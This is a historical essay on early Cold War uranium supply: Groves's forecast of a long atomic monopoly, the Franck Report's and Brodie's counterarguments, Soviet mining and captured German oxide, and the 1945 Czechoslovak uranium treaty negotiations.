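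In the letter, Groves also made no allowance for uranium discoveries in the Soviet Union, which was largely unprospected and was the only country on his list of likely challengers that he did not qualify with "possibly". He thought discoveries were possible in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, but dismissed them because those territories lacked the industry to use the uranium.

Groves qualified his figures, calling them "rough approximations intended to show the general order of magnitude" and warning that the picture was constantly changing. He also wanted the letter kept from American citizens who might try to profit from it. This secrecy meant that mining geologists outside the programme could not correct him.

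### Soviet industry and the twenty years

Groves gave his dates in public on 29 November 1945, when the senators asked him how long another nation would need to build a bomb. He gave no date for a Soviet bomb in the letter.

He said other countries could match the fundamental science in about two years if they made a serious effort, but getting from there to a bomb would take much longer. A nation working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, and he thought 20 more likely. A nation working openly, with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland, could do it in five to seven. He included Switzerland because it made precision machinery.

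Groves based the long estimate on the difficulty of the plants that made the explosive material, which worried him more than the scientific work at Los Alamos. Some of these plants had spent long periods "over the edge on the failure side". At Hanford the DuPont company had used more than 10,000 subcontractors. At least half of them needed special know-how, some of which had taken American industry over 18 months to acquire. Groves said the small reactor in Tennessee that served as Hanford's pilot plant had taught the builders very little, and compared it to having the headline of a three-column newspaper story without the story. Buying the machines and expertise abroad would reveal a country's project, so a country that wanted secrecy would first have to train its own managers and workmen.

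This argument did not mention uranium ore. Senator Thomas Hart asked whether Groves had anything to add about raw materials. "Not in an open hearing, sir," Groves replied, and he warned the reporters behind him not to read anything into his refusal. Groves may therefore have had Soviet ore in mind when he said 20 years, and his letter four days later shows that he thought the ore was poor.

Two other parts of the testimony suggest that ore contributed little to the estimate. Senator Millard Tydings asked how long a leading nation would need if the funds and "the material" were available, and Groves again answered 15 to 20 years. Groves also said that help could shorten the work to five or seven years, and the help he described consisted of designs, specifications, metallurgical processes and Swiss machine tools. Such help could not have saved the Soviet Union ten years if a lack of ore had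 been holding it back.

In a 1948 *Saturday Evening Post* article that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes, Groves still argued that the Soviet Union lacked "enough precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to come close to repeating the Manhattan Project. The 20-year forecast was thus mainly a judgment about Soviet industry. His belief that uranium was scarce gave him a separate reason for confidence, since even with good engineers, the Soviet Union would have had to find uranium.

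The industrial judgment had little evidence behind it. When the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, asked whether the figures were "a pure guess", Groves said they were his guess, based on what the work had required of the Americans. He conceded that some countries had "a wall around them" and that a guess about those was less reliable. But he thought his estimate might equally be too low, and that the true figure could be 40 or 50 years. People who had been in some of these countries had told him that those countries might never build a bomb, because under their system nobody would dare to make the necessary mistakes.

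Groves also testified that he knew of no nation pursuing the bomb nearly as vigorously as the United States. Yet he had reported in his April memorandum that the Soviet government had been trying since early 1943, partly through espionage, to obtain detailed information about the project. He considered how a rival would fare in complete isolation or with open Western help, but not how it would fare if it obtained some of that help by spying.

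Another of Groves's answers was much closer to the Soviet timetable. On the first day of the hearing he said that, with full authority, he could repeat the project from nothing in about two years, using what the United States now knew but not its notebooks. McMahon asked whether a country could go faster by concentrating on the best single process and putting up flimsy buildings. Groves said that relying on one process would lengthen the job to three years, or perhaps four. The Soviet Union did concentrate first on plutonium. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) dates the Soviet project's rise to first national priority to the weeks and months after Hiroshima, and the test came four years later. To get from four years to 20, Groves had to assume that Soviet industry would take about five times as long as American industry to do the same work.

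### The Franck Report on ore

Some of the project's scientists had rejected the prediction of a long monopoly before the first bomb exploded. In June 1945 a group at the Chicago laboratory under the physicist James Franck sent a memorandum to the Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (1945) is best known for urging a demonstration of the bomb before any use against Japan. The group also considered how long the American lead would last, because its case for international control depended on the answer.

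Franck and his colleagues considered three ways the United States might hope to stay safe. They argued that secrecy would work for at most a few years, since Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps. Industrial superiority would give the United States more and better bombs, but an enemy with a smaller arsenal could still destroy American cities in a surprise attack.

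The third way was to monopolise the raw material. The group accepted that the West controlled the largest known uranium deposits, but gave three reasons to doubt that this would keep the Soviet Union from obtaining uranium. The old mines in Czechoslovakia lay outside Western control. The Soviet Union was known to be mining radium on its own territory, so it had at least some uranium ore. It also covered a fifth of the earth's land area. The group did not know how much uranium Soviet geologists had found, but thought the chance that so large a country had no large reserves was "too small to serve as a basis for security".

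The last argument is the most important because it counts the size of unexplored territory as evidence. Groves added up the deposits already described and treated unexplored areas as nearly empty, while Franck's group asked how likely they were to be empty. With so little prospecting to go on, an area's size was a reasonable guide to whether it held uranium, and a policy of denial would fail if even one unexplored area held a few hundred tonnes. The argument showed that the United States could not safely plan on the Soviet Union having no ore, but not how rich any Soviet ore would be or how soon anyone would find it.

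The group expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard. The first figure was right for the Soviet Union. This may have been partly luck, since the group gave no calculation and wrote about "other nations" in general. Some short forecasts were also badly wrong. In the autumn of 1945 the press reported that the British physicist Marcus Oliphant believed any nation could have the bomb within six months. Groves correctly told the senators that this was impossible.

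Although the group thought that the United States could not corner uranium, it proposed rationing it as perhaps the simplest form of international control. An international board would station agents at the mines and allot each nation too little ore for large-scale isotope separation. The two positions are consistent because the board's agents would work inside every country, with its government's consent, and could count ore from mines not yet discovered in 1945. The Trust, by contrast, could only buy ore from governments willing to sell.

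### Brodie and the price of ore

Franck's group had argued that the Soviet Union probably had uranium, but that did not answer Groves's claim that Soviet ore would cost too much to use. At the hearing, Senator McMahon challenged the general idea that cost would be an obstacle, telling Groves that it had "never been a factor in the making of warfare". He recalled an American financial attaché who had predicted before the war that Hitler could not afford to fight.

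Groves replied, reasonably, that money as such might not matter but economic power did, by which he meant factories, raw materials and labour. A government that put these into a bomb could not use them for anything else. He doubted that countries that said they needed American money to subsist could "embark on something of this scale so blithely", and suggested that they would have to think about how far to cut their people's rations. This is a stronger argument than the one in his letter, because it considers what a country would have to give up instead of how much it would spend. But the sacrifice would deter only a government that minded it, and a dictatorship could impose one that American voters would have refused.

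Digging poor ore takes a great deal of physical labour, and Groves's testimony to the senators also suggested that mining would be the easiest part of the work for such a government. When Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether a country could run the plants with slave labour, Groves cited American prisoners of war in a Japanese machine shop. He said forced labour was useful only for "plain physical labor, like shoveling dirt", and worthless in complicated processes, where a man could secretly turn a valve.

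The most thorough answer on cost came from Yale University, in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which examined how the bomb would affect war and diplomacy. Bernard Brodie, a specialist in naval strategy, edited the book and wrote its two chapters on the weapon. The draft is dated 15 February 1946. One surviving copy, marked 25 March, belonged to General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, so the argument reached the top of the army within months of Groves's letter.

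Brodie maintained that, in relation to the bomb's destructive power, the world's raw materials for it "must be considered abundant". He pointed out that uranium is about a thousand times as common in the earth's crust as gold and more common than silver or mercury. He agreed in part with the official view, because fifty years of radioactivity measurements made it rather unlikely that anyone would find wholly new deposits as good as those in Canada or the Congo. But he thought regions already known to contain uranium might well hold much more than anyone had suspected, and he found it hardly conceivable that no more workable deposits would turn up in European and Asiatic Russia.

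His economic argument was more original. Mining the ore and extracting the uranium made up so small a fraction of a bomb's cost that a government could afford to use much poorer ore, "within certain wide limits". He contrasted this with radium, where the cost of treating the ore had largely determined which mines could survive.

The arithmetic supports him. If ore accounts for a share *s* of the total cost, and its cost rises by a factor *k*, then

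new total cost ÷ old total cost = 1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

In April 1945 the Trust had $25 million to spend, about 1.2% of the roughly $2.1 billion that the Manhattan Project had cost by November. Other contracts also paid for ore, so ore's true share of the cost was higher. If it was 2%, a tenfold rise in the price of ore would have raised the cost of the whole project by only 18%. A hundredfold rise would have roughly tripled the cost, which shows why Brodie needed to mention limits.

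Brodie expected the cost of each additional bomb to fall to about $1 million, which by his figures was less than the price of two fully equipped B-17 bombers. One atomic bomb could do perhaps a billion dollars' worth of damage, so even at three times the price it would have been a bargain for a government that wanted the weapon.

Brodie overstated his case when he turned to ordinary rock. He pointed out that miners commonly worked gold ore with only a fifth of an ounce of metal per ton, and that vast quantities of granite contained between a fifth of an ounce and an ounce of uranium per ton. But a gold mine can make a profit from a small amount of metal, while an atomic project needs 100 tons of uranium. Extracting that much from granite would mean crushing between 3 and 16 million tonnes of rock, even if the plant recovered all the uranium. Brodie's argument did not need granite, since even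 ore containing 0.1% uranium is about thirty times richer than the best granite he cited.

Low-cost uranium can also be slow to obtain. A government can decide in a day to pay any price for it, but its geologists must still find the ore, and its engineers must open mines and build mills. Groves could have made a respectable case that this work would delay a rival for as long as it took to complete. He relied instead on the expense, which would stop a rival only until it decided to pay.

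Brodie gave Czechoslovakia less weight than Franck's group did. Its mines had produced only 15 to 20 tons of uranium oxide a year before the war, and he thought that even a strenuous effort could not increase this very much. At that rate, the Soviet Union would have needed six to eight years to collect 100 tons of uranium metal from Czech ore alone. He was confident about Soviet supplies mainly because he expected geologists to find uranium within the Soviet Union.

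### Enough bombs

Brodie also explained why the Trust's share of the world's uranium mattered less than it seemed to. If 2,000 atomic bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, he wrote, it would make relatively little difference that one side had 2,000 and the other 6,000, though with most weapons a three-to-one lead is a great advantage. He quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of Los Alamos, who thought that a country with very few bombs could put any other out of action. Groves had conceded to the senators that it would do the United States no good to be a few steps ahead if its rivals were close behind "and they have enough".

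Once Groves had accepted that, controlling 97% of the world's uranium output could no longer guarantee security. It could ensure that the United States had more bombs than the Soviet Union, perhaps many times more, but the Soviet Union could still build enough unless the remaining uranium was too little for a handful of bombs. Groves's figures gave no reason to think it was.

Scarcity would have mattered more for a large arsenal, and Brodie was too confident that one could be built. He thought a great power might have 5,000 bombs after ten or fifteen years of production. The first Soviet production reactor needed about 60 tonnes of natural uranium for each plutonium bomb. At that rate, 5,000 bombs would have required about 300,000 tonnes, roughly 40 times what the Americans had collected by January 1947. Better reactors and the reuse of spent uranium would reduce the figure, but the deposits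 known in 1946 could not have supported many programmes on that scale.

### The forecast in Washington

Groves did not change his mind. According to Brodie, he told a public meeting in Washington on 11 December 1945 that the bomb was a problem for "our grandchildren". When someone objected that almost all the scientists who had built it disagreed, he answered that the problem was one of engineering and that they did not understand it. Brodie thought that Groves might be right about Soviet engineering but that he underrated how much the United States had already given away. Its most valuable secret had been that a bomb was possible, which everyone had known since 6 August.

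The expectation of a long monopoly influenced later government decisions. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, describes how officials dismantled much of the wartime organisation that had tracked the German bomb project and rebuilt it without urgency. American scientific and intelligence leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, before a Soviet bomb. The foreword to Shamberg's study describes a similar assumption behind containment, the American policy of resisting Soviet expansion. Its first planners expected perhaps 15 years of watchful restraint and assumed the Soviet Union was about a decade away from a usable bomb.

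Houghton argues that the assumption then became self-reinforcing. Officials expected a late Soviet bomb, so they were slow to improve intelligence collection, and they had too little intelligence to make them doubt the date.

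## Soviet home ore and the oxide captured in Germany

Groves was right about the Soviet ore known in 1945. It was poor and scarce, and much of it lay in mountains without roads. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) cites a report by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project, that his laboratory had only seven tonnes of uranium oxide in May 1945. That oxide contained about six tonnes of metal, and a first plutonium bomb required 150 to 200 tonnes. Three years later Soviet engineers had enough uranium to fill Reactor A.

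### The radium mines

In 1899 a prospector looking for copper took a rock sample at Tiuia-Muiun, on the edge of the Fergana Valley in what is now Kyrgyzstan. Scientists in St Petersburg found uranium in it, and in 1908 a private company opened a mine there to extract radium. According to *Physics Today*, the Soviet state restarted production in 1923 and dug 5,000 tonnes of ore before miners struck groundwater in 1936 and the mine closed. The ore contained between 0.14 and 4.52% uranium oxide, richer than most of the ore the bomb project later used, and it yielded 17 to 20 grams of radium.

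Uranium ore typically holds one gram of radium for every three tonnes of uranium. By that ratio, the ore from Tiuia-Muiun contained at least 50 tonnes of uranium, about as much as the first Soviet reactor would need. But uranium was then a waste product of the radium industry, and at the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had only 1.5 tonnes of it.

The other important deposit was at Taboshar in northern Tajikistan. Geologists found it in the mid-1920s by tracing a radioactive museum sample to its origin. The mine worked only intermittently because its radium was expensive to extract, and salt water that oil drillers had struck at Ukhta, in the north of European Russia, became the main Soviet source of radium. Franck's group in Chicago took Soviet radium mining as a sign that the Soviet Union had uranium ore. It did have some, but by then it could obtain radium without mining ore.

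The discovery of fission gave Soviet geologists a reason to look for uranium itself. In 1940 the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and two of his former pupils lobbied the Academy of Sciences, which set up a Commission on the Uranium Problem under one of the pupils, the radiochemist Vitaly Khlopin. The scientists planned to prospect around Fergana, where they could count on finding uranium, but not rich ore. According to Ichikawa, the search that began in 1940 also located deposits at Krivoi Rog in Ukraine and near Stavropol in the North Caucasus. Germany invaded in June 1941, before anyone could develop them, and the commission stopped work.

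### Wartime orders

On 27 November 1942 the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet, ordered uranium mining to begin. In August 1943 it told the responsible ministries to plan for at least 100 tonnes in 1944. By December they expected ten tonnes of uranium salts. Kurchatov wrote on 22 December to Mikhail Pervukhin, who supervised the project for the government, that raw material was still the bottleneck. Ten tonnes was far too little for a reactor, and he could no longer say when one would start. The letter appears in НП «Висмутяне»'s *Уран для мира* (2014), a history by veterans of the Soviet uranium company in East Germany.

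Kurchatov was asking for more resources, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But his letter is better evidence of delay than anything the participants said later, because he wrote it while waiting for the uranium.

The shortage arose partly because the Soviet government, fighting for survival, had put very little effort into mining uranium. Shamberg reports that as late as 2 April 1945 the uranium mines had only 565 workers, including builders. Donkeys and occasionally camels carried the ore down mountain paths in the Pamirs. The low output of those years is therefore weak evidence of how much the country could have mined.

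The Soviet government also ordered uranium from the United States in 1943 under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid. Groves let the order through because he thought a refusal would hint at the state of his own project. He also hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. The Soviet Union received about 300 kilograms of uranium oxide and nitrate and 10 kilograms of metal, too little to make any difference to a reactor.

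On 8 December 1944 the State Defence Committee handed the uranium mines to the NKVD, the secret police. Its head, Lavrentiy Beria, had argued that the existing managers were not finding the metal. The NKVD ran the labour camps and had used convicts to build remote mining works such as the Norilsk nickel combine. According to *Physics Today*, the NKVD counted 430 tons of available ore in spring 1945. If this was rock of the usual Central Asian grade, it contained only about 300 kilograms of uranium. The figure may instead refer to the uranium content of the known deposits, in which case the Soviet Union had already located enough for a first bomb but had hardly begun to mine it.

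### Combine No. 6

On 15 May 1945 the State Defence Committee founded Combine No. 6 to mine and process the ore of Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. It began with seven mines and five processing plants. During 1945 the number of people mining uranium or building the works rose from 300 to 10,000. Many of the builders were convicts or "special settlers", people whom the police had exiled. The NKVD also sent prisoners into mines and mills that had once employed ordinary workers. Groves had thought forced labour useful only for digging.

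Ichikawa puts the combine's staff at 9,897 in April 1947. That was nearly a quarter of everyone employed by the First Chief Directorate, the agency that ran the bomb project. The staff had grown to 21,120 by October 1949 and 32,039 by 1951. It is unclear how many were prisoners.

In 1946 the combine mined 18,000 tonnes of ore. Central Asian ore averaged 0.07% uranium that December, and Soviet plants recovered on average 56% of the metal, so the expected yield was

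18,000 tonnes × 0.07% × 56% ≈ 7 tonnes

The combine reported seven tonnes, which is consistent with the other two figures. It had to dig and treat about 2,600 tonnes of rock for each tonne of uranium. It produced less than two tonnes of ore per employee that year, which suggests that most of the workers were still building mines, roads and mills.

At seven tonnes a year, the combine would have needed 17 to 21 years to fill Reactor A, which held 120 to 150 tonnes. An American analyst who knew these figures and assumed constant output could have reached Groves's estimate of twenty years from the ore supply alone. But the combine was only a year old and could expand. The ore did not improve, averaging 0.06% in March 1951, so the combine raised output mainly by digging more rock.

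Expansion on this scale was expensive, and Groves had discounted the Soviet threat because he assumed Moscow would care about cost. The combine's budget was 196 million roubles in 1946 and 249 million in 1947. In early 1946 it received more than any other production site in the directorate, including the plutonium works in the Urals. The directorate had an open account at the state bank. After a talk with Stalin, Kurchatov noted that Stalin wanted the work done quickly, in crude basic forms and with every available resource, and saw no point in looking for cheap ways to do it.

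The government also stepped up its search for new ore. It sent out 90 prospecting parties in 1945, and by the middle of 1946 there were 320. A decree of March 1946 promised a prize to geologists who found a deposit with at least 1,000 tonnes of uranium at a grade of 1% or more, about fourteen times the grade the combine was mining. The leader of the party would receive a furnished house, a car, double pay, free schooling for his children and free travel for life.

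At first, prospectors found little rich ore but plenty of poor ore. In January 1947 the estimate of Soviet reserves was about 1,400 tonnes of uranium, several times what a first bomb required even after processing losses. The true total was far larger. *USSR Uranium Raw Material Base* (Laverov, Velichkin and colleagues, 1993), a report by a Soviet delegation to the International Atomic Energy Agency, put the original resources of the combine's main ore region at 20,000 tonnes. The two largest deposits there held 4,500 tonnes each, and vein ore grades ranged from hundredths to tenths of a percent. The Krivoi Rog region in Ukraine had another 35,900 tonnes.

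Groves was therefore right about the quality of Soviet ore but wrong about its quantity. These two regions alone held nearly 300 times as much uranium as the first bomb needed, not counting the large deposits that prospectors later found in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. But in 1945 most of that uranium was still undiscovered or unmined, and Kurchatov needed about 50 tonnes at once for his first reactor.

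### The barrels in the tannery

Germany had the uranium he needed. The German army had overrun Belgium in 1940, and the Belgian stocks included uranium from the Congo, a source that the Trust was trying to close to everyone else. In April 1945 a Soviet agent in London reported that the Germans had moved uranium from Belgium and France to Silesia and other parts of eastern Germany.

In early May a team of Soviet physicists flew to Berlin under Avraamy Zavenyagin, a deputy head of the NKVD. Several were disguised as NKVD colonels. Their task was to find out how far the Germans had got with a bomb and to collect scientists and equipment. Two of the physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, decided to look for the Belgian uranium as well, and Zavenyagin gave them a car and a driver.

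Oleynikov describes their search. At a wartime gas mask factory in Berlin's Grünau district, a bookkeeper directed them to a small building where someone had experimented with uranium. The factory's records showed that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tonnes of uranium, but not its final destination. In Potsdam the two men learned the name of the head of the company's Belgian office, and Soviet military counterintelligence arrested him. He refused to tell the physicists where the uranium was, but after a night of interrogation he named a town, Neustadt.

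Germany had about twenty towns called Neustadt, ten of them in the Soviet zone. Khariton and Kikoin visited nine of the ten without success. In the last, Neustadt am Glewe (now Neustadt-Glewe), they found a tannery warehouse full of barrels of lead for treating hides. The chief engineer mentioned that another firm had left some goods beside them, which turned out to be barrels holding more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. When Kikoin telephoned Zavenyagin to ask for a column of lorries, Zavenyagin at first thought he was joking. Townspeople loaded the lorries in a day.

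Another Soviet team found nearly 100 tonnes of fairly pure oxide at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, where the Auer company had refined uranium for the German project. Groves had tried to prevent this by requesting an air raid on the plant, because American ground forces could not reach it. On 15 March 1945, 612 bombers dropped nearly 1,700 tonnes of bombs. The raid flattened the buildings, but much of the oxide survived.

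Kurchatov wrote in 1946 that the search teams had brought home 300 tonnes of uranium oxide and other compounds. An official report to Stalin in January of that year put the total from Germany and Czechoslovakia at 220 tonnes, measured as metal. The two figures probably describe much the same material, since 300 tonnes of mixed compounds would contain 220 to 250 tonnes of uranium. About 25 of the 220 tonnes came from existing Czech stocks, which leaves about 195 tonnes from Germany.

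### The larger stock at Stassfurt

The Soviet teams had missed the largest store. In April 1945 an NKVD officer named Sidenko reported that in 1941 and 1942 a warehouse at Stassfurt in central Germany had held about 1,200 tonnes of sodium uranate, a partly refined uranium compound from Belgium. The Germans had returned 150 to 200 tonnes to Belgium in 1944, and the rest was still at Stassfurt.

The Allies had agreed that Stassfurt would lie in the Soviet occupation zone, but American troops were closer. According to the НП «Висмутяне» history, the American commanders hesitated to break the agreement until General Omar Bradley dismissed their objection. Starting on 15 April, an American technical team took five or six days to move nearly all the uranium and its paperwork into the British zone. The same history suggests that the barrels at Neustadt, the Soviet project's most famous find, were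 part of this cargo that got stuck near the border between the zones.

Sodium uranate is about three-quarters uranium by weight, so the roughly 1,000 tonnes left at Stassfurt contained about 750 tonnes of uranium. The Western allies therefore removed nearly four times as much uranium from Germany as the Soviet Union did. In a few days, they kept enough uranium for about four first-bomb programmes from the Soviet Union, much more than the Trust's agreements with Brazil or the Dutch ever kept from anyone.

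Yet the removal did not prevent the Soviet Union from obtaining a first reactor load. The Allies took about four-fifths of the German uranium, but the remaining fifth was close to the amount a first bomb required. Groves's 97% of world output had the same weakness, since a small remainder could be enough. Also, no one could be sure that all the German uranium had been found. On 9 August 1949, less than three weeks before the Soviet test, German workers cleaning out a disused salt mine found another 15 barrels containing 3.5 tonnes of yellow powder that was up to 65% uranium.

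### Fuel for the first two reactors

The 100 tonnes of oxide from the tannery contained about 85 tonnes of uranium metal. F-1, Kurchatov's experimental reactor in Moscow, needed 46 tonnes according to Oleynikov and about 50 according to Shamberg. The tannery oxide alone could therefore have supplied the reactor, with 35 tonnes or more left over.

German uranium supplied at least half of what the F-1 reactor needed, and probably most of it. Shamberg reports that Plant No. 12, a former munitions works at Elektrostal near Moscow, made the reactor's fuel blocks from it. Soviet mines could not have supplied enough in time. Ichikawa notes that by the end of 1946 they had provided less than half of what F-1 needed.

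Reactor A was much larger, and the source of its fuel is less certain. Oleynikov puts its first load at 150 tonnes, above Diakov's 120 to 130, and concludes that the uranium seized before the autumn of 1945 was enough to start both reactors. By his figures, the two loads total 196 tonnes and the captured metal about 220, which leaves little room for losses in refining. Plant No. 12 could also use ore from the new mines, which by then were producing far more than the captured stocks had contained.

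### Soviet supply from 1945 to 1950

Figures in the НП «Висмутяне» history show how quickly this supply grew. They give the tonnes of uranium in the ore that each country produced for the Soviet project, excluding the material seized in 1945.

| Year | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria | Poland | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | – | – | – | – | 15 |
| 1946 | 50 | 16 | 18 | 27 | – | 110 |
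| 1947 | 129 | 150 | 49 | 8 | 2 | 338 |
| 1948 | 183 | 321 | 103 | 18 | 9 | 634 |
| 1949 | 279 | 768 | 147 | 30 | 43 | 1,267 |
| 1950 | 417 | 1,224 | 281 | 71 | 64 | 2,057 |
| Total | 1,072 | 2,479 | 599 | 154 | 119 | 4,422 |

*Figures are rounded, so some rows and columns do not add up exactly.*

Soviet mines increased their output more than eightfold between 1946 and 1950, although their ore remained very poor. Their share of the total still fell from 45% to 20% because output in Saxony grew much faster. Three-quarters of all the uranium in the table dates from 1949 and 1950, so most of it came too late for the first bomb and went towards later weapons.

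The largest foreign supplier in 1946 was Bulgaria, where the Germans had mined uranium at Bukhovo during the war. Soviet intelligence learned of this by February 1945. In October Moscow signed an agreement with the Bulgarian government for a joint mining company and sent more than 300 specialists. The Polish ore came from Schmiedeberg in Silesia, which a Soviet mining engineer had inspected in 1945 and judged unlikely ever to be a source of uranium concentrate. Poland provided less than 3% of the total.

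Ichikawa's figures for 1946, taken from published Soviet documents, seem to contradict the table. He reports that the Soviet Union obtained 100.8 tonnes that year, 62 of them from abroad. The foreign figure is close to the table's, but the domestic one is 39 tonnes instead of 50. He also reports that Combine No. 6 produced seven tonnes and the mines of Ukraine and the North Caucasus 13.4, only about 20 tonnes together.

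Most of the difference probably comes from counting uranium at different stages. The 20 tonnes is what the plants extracted from the ore. If they recovered 56%, the ore they treated held about 36 tonnes, close to the 39 in the national total. That total therefore seems to be for uranium in the ore before processing, as in the table. Nothing obvious explains the remaining gap between 39 and 50 tonnes.

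The figure of 13.4 tonnes of uranium from Ukraine and the Caucasus is also doubtful. Mines there reportedly produced 13,500 tonnes of ore, and the two main Ukrainian mines averaged 0.05% uranium. At that grade, the ore would have contained less than seven tonnes of uranium. Either much of the ore came from richer deposits or one of the numbers is wrong.

### How long the shortage delayed the bomb

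A shortage of uranium clearly delayed F-1. Kurchatov could not set a date for the reactor in December 1943, and he still had only seven tonnes of oxide when the war in Europe ended. He also lacked pure enough graphite, which Soviet industry could not make until about August 1945, and the project became the government's first priority only after Hiroshima. The German oxide reached the Soviet Union by the end of 1945, so during 1946 refining delayed the reactor more than the supply of ore did. Metallurgists turned the oxide into pure metal between June and November, and F-1 started at the end of the year.

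Khariton later recalled that Kurchatov believed the captured oxide had saved about a year. Versions of the remark differ on whether it saved that time for the whole project or for the first plutonium reactor. Both versions appear to come from Khariton, so they are a single recollection of one man's opinion, though Kurchatov knew the project better than anyone.

Together, F-1 and Reactor A needed 166 to 196 tonnes of uranium metal. At 56% recovery, miners had to dig ore containing about 300 to 350 tonnes of uranium to supply them.

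Suppose first that the Soviet teams had captured no oxide in Germany, but that mines at home and abroad had produced as much as they did. The mines would have reached the required total in the summer of 1947. If milling and refining took six months, which is a guess, the fuel would have been ready in early 1948, and Reactor A could still have started on time that June. F-1 would have started a few months late, in early 1947.

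If the Soviet Union had obtained no foreign uranium, its own mines would have reached the total between July and November 1948, and Reactor A would have started in the first months of 1949, about eight to eleven months later than it did. The delay might have been shorter, because without foreign ore the government would have sent more miners to Central Asia and Ukraine.

On tonnage alone, Kurchatov's estimate of a year saved looks somewhat high for the captured oxide and about right for all foreign uranium together. But the oxide was already refined, so staff at Plant No. 12 could learn to make pure metal while the mills in Central Asia were still under construction. Had F-1 started later, the designers of Reactor A would also have had less time to learn from it. The oxide therefore plausibly saved several months to a year.

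Oleynikov goes much further, concluding that German resources saved the Soviet programme up to five years. He counts German scientists and equipment as well as uranium, and gives no calculation. Uranium cannot account for a saving that long, because by the end of 1949 Soviet mines alone had produced ore containing 655 tonnes of it, enough after processing losses to fill both reactors about twice.

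## Jáchymov and the secret treaty of November 1945

Nobody in Moscow could count on that output in August 1945. The ore that Soviet miners dug that year contained only 15 tonnes of uranium, and the German oxide was a one-time windfall. The best-known uranium mine in Europe was at Jáchymov, in the mountains along Czechoslovakia's border with Saxony. Marie and Pierre Curie had discovered radium in waste from its paint factory. *History of Uranium Mining in Central Europe* (René, 2018) puts the mine's output from 1853 to 1945 at 469.5 tonnes of uranium, or about five tonnes a year. At that rate the mine would have taken 30 to 40 years to supply a first bomb programme. Soviet specialists expected to find only about 1,000 tonnes more.

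The Jáchymov mine was ready to work. In February 1945 it had 245 labourers, 115 of them Soviet prisoners of war and the rest Germans. The fighting had largely spared the district, and a Czech engineer who inspected the shafts in May found them in good order. Bulgaria supplied more uranium than Czechoslovakia in 1946, so René overstates the case in calling Jáchymov the only deposit in the Soviet sphere that miners could exploit at once.

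### Two drafts

Beria received a report on Czechoslovak uranium in February 1945, and Ichikawa dates the first Soviet proposal for a secret agreement to March. Zeman's *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* dates the Red Army's occupation of the mines to August, after Hiroshima. According to Hakl's history of the Czechoslovak uranium industry, *Vznik a vývoj uranového průmyslu v Československu v letech 1945-1960* (2021), about sixty soldiers moved in without the Czechoslovak government's knowledge. They admitted only people with a pass from the Soviet staff in Karlovy Vary, the nearest large town.

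On 26 August a Soviet general arrived with Colonel Semyon Alexandrov, a geologist who worked for the NKVD. They spent two days in the mines and asked whether any other foreign delegations had been there. The Czechoslovak defence and foreign ministries did not know how to respond. Zdeněk Fierlinger, the Social Democratic prime minister, advised them not to hinder further visits.

Negotiations began the same month under the code name Chalupa ("cottage"). At first only Fierlinger represented Czechoslovakia, with President Edvard Beneš's knowledge. Alexandrov and Ivan Bakulin, a Soviet trade official, represented the Soviet Union. The two sides exchanged drafts in September, and the treaty of 23 November was a compromise between them.

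| | Czechoslovak draft, 19 September | Soviet draft, 26 September | Treaty, 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the mines | Czechoslovak state | Joint company, half Soviet | Czechoslovak state |
| Soviet share of the ore | Half | All | All except what a joint commission left in the country |
| Management | Czechoslovak | Czechoslovak chairman, Soviet chief executive | Joint commission, Soviet technical director |
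| Security | Czechoslovak | Not specified | Rules set by the joint commission |

The Soviet draft also counted the money that Germany had invested in Jáchymov during the war as part of Moscow's contribution to the company.

On 26 September Alexandrov openly told Fierlinger and the ministers of the interior, defence and industry why the Soviet Union wanted the uranium. Tomek's *Československý uran 1945* quotes him as saying that the reserves at Jáchymov looked fairly small, but that uranium was important for making an atomic bomb. He said President Truman had declared that only America would make the bomb, and the Soviet Union wanted to make it too. In November Fierlinger nevertheless told his deputy prime ministers that Moscow was looking especially at economic uses of atomic energy.

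### What Prague hoped to gain

Fierlinger was, in Zeman's words, "always anxious to please Stalin", yet he and the industry minister, Bohumil Laušman, refused the joint company. Their government was about to nationalise much of Czechoslovak industry, including foreign-owned firms, and a half-Soviet mine would have given other foreign investors a precedent to cite. As a sign of goodwill, the government gave the Soviet Union the uranium it already had in store.

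In return, Fierlinger hoped to gain land. On 7 October he told Beneš that Moscow would support Czechoslovak claims against Poland around Ratibor, Hlubčice and Kladsko. He knew this would appeal to Beneš, who had fought for every possible piece of territory after the First World War. Beneš objected only to giving the Soviet Union all the ore.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, kept demanding a joint company. On 23 October Fierlinger answered that he could accept everything else, but that if Moscow insisted on this point he would have to inform his whole cabinet, and the debate might delay or wreck the agreement. Because both men wanted to keep the matter from most of the Czechoslovak government, the threat worked, and Molotov gave way on 4 November.

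Under Bakulin's next draft, the treaty would have run for thirty years and all the ore would have gone to the Soviet Union. Beneš wanted twenty years and some ore for Czechoslovak science. He got the twenty years and a promise that up to 10% of the ore could stay in the country during the first five years. According to Hakl, the Soviet members of the commission later refused to leave even that much.

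The other ministers understood little about what they were selling. On 17 November, Jan Šrámek, the elderly priest who led the Catholic party, asked how the price would be set and insisted that it be adequate. Uranium had no world market price, and Zeman thinks Šrámek was probably confusing it with radium. Jaroslav Stránský, another deputy prime minister, expected the business to be profitable and wanted Czechoslovakia to keep control of the enterprise.

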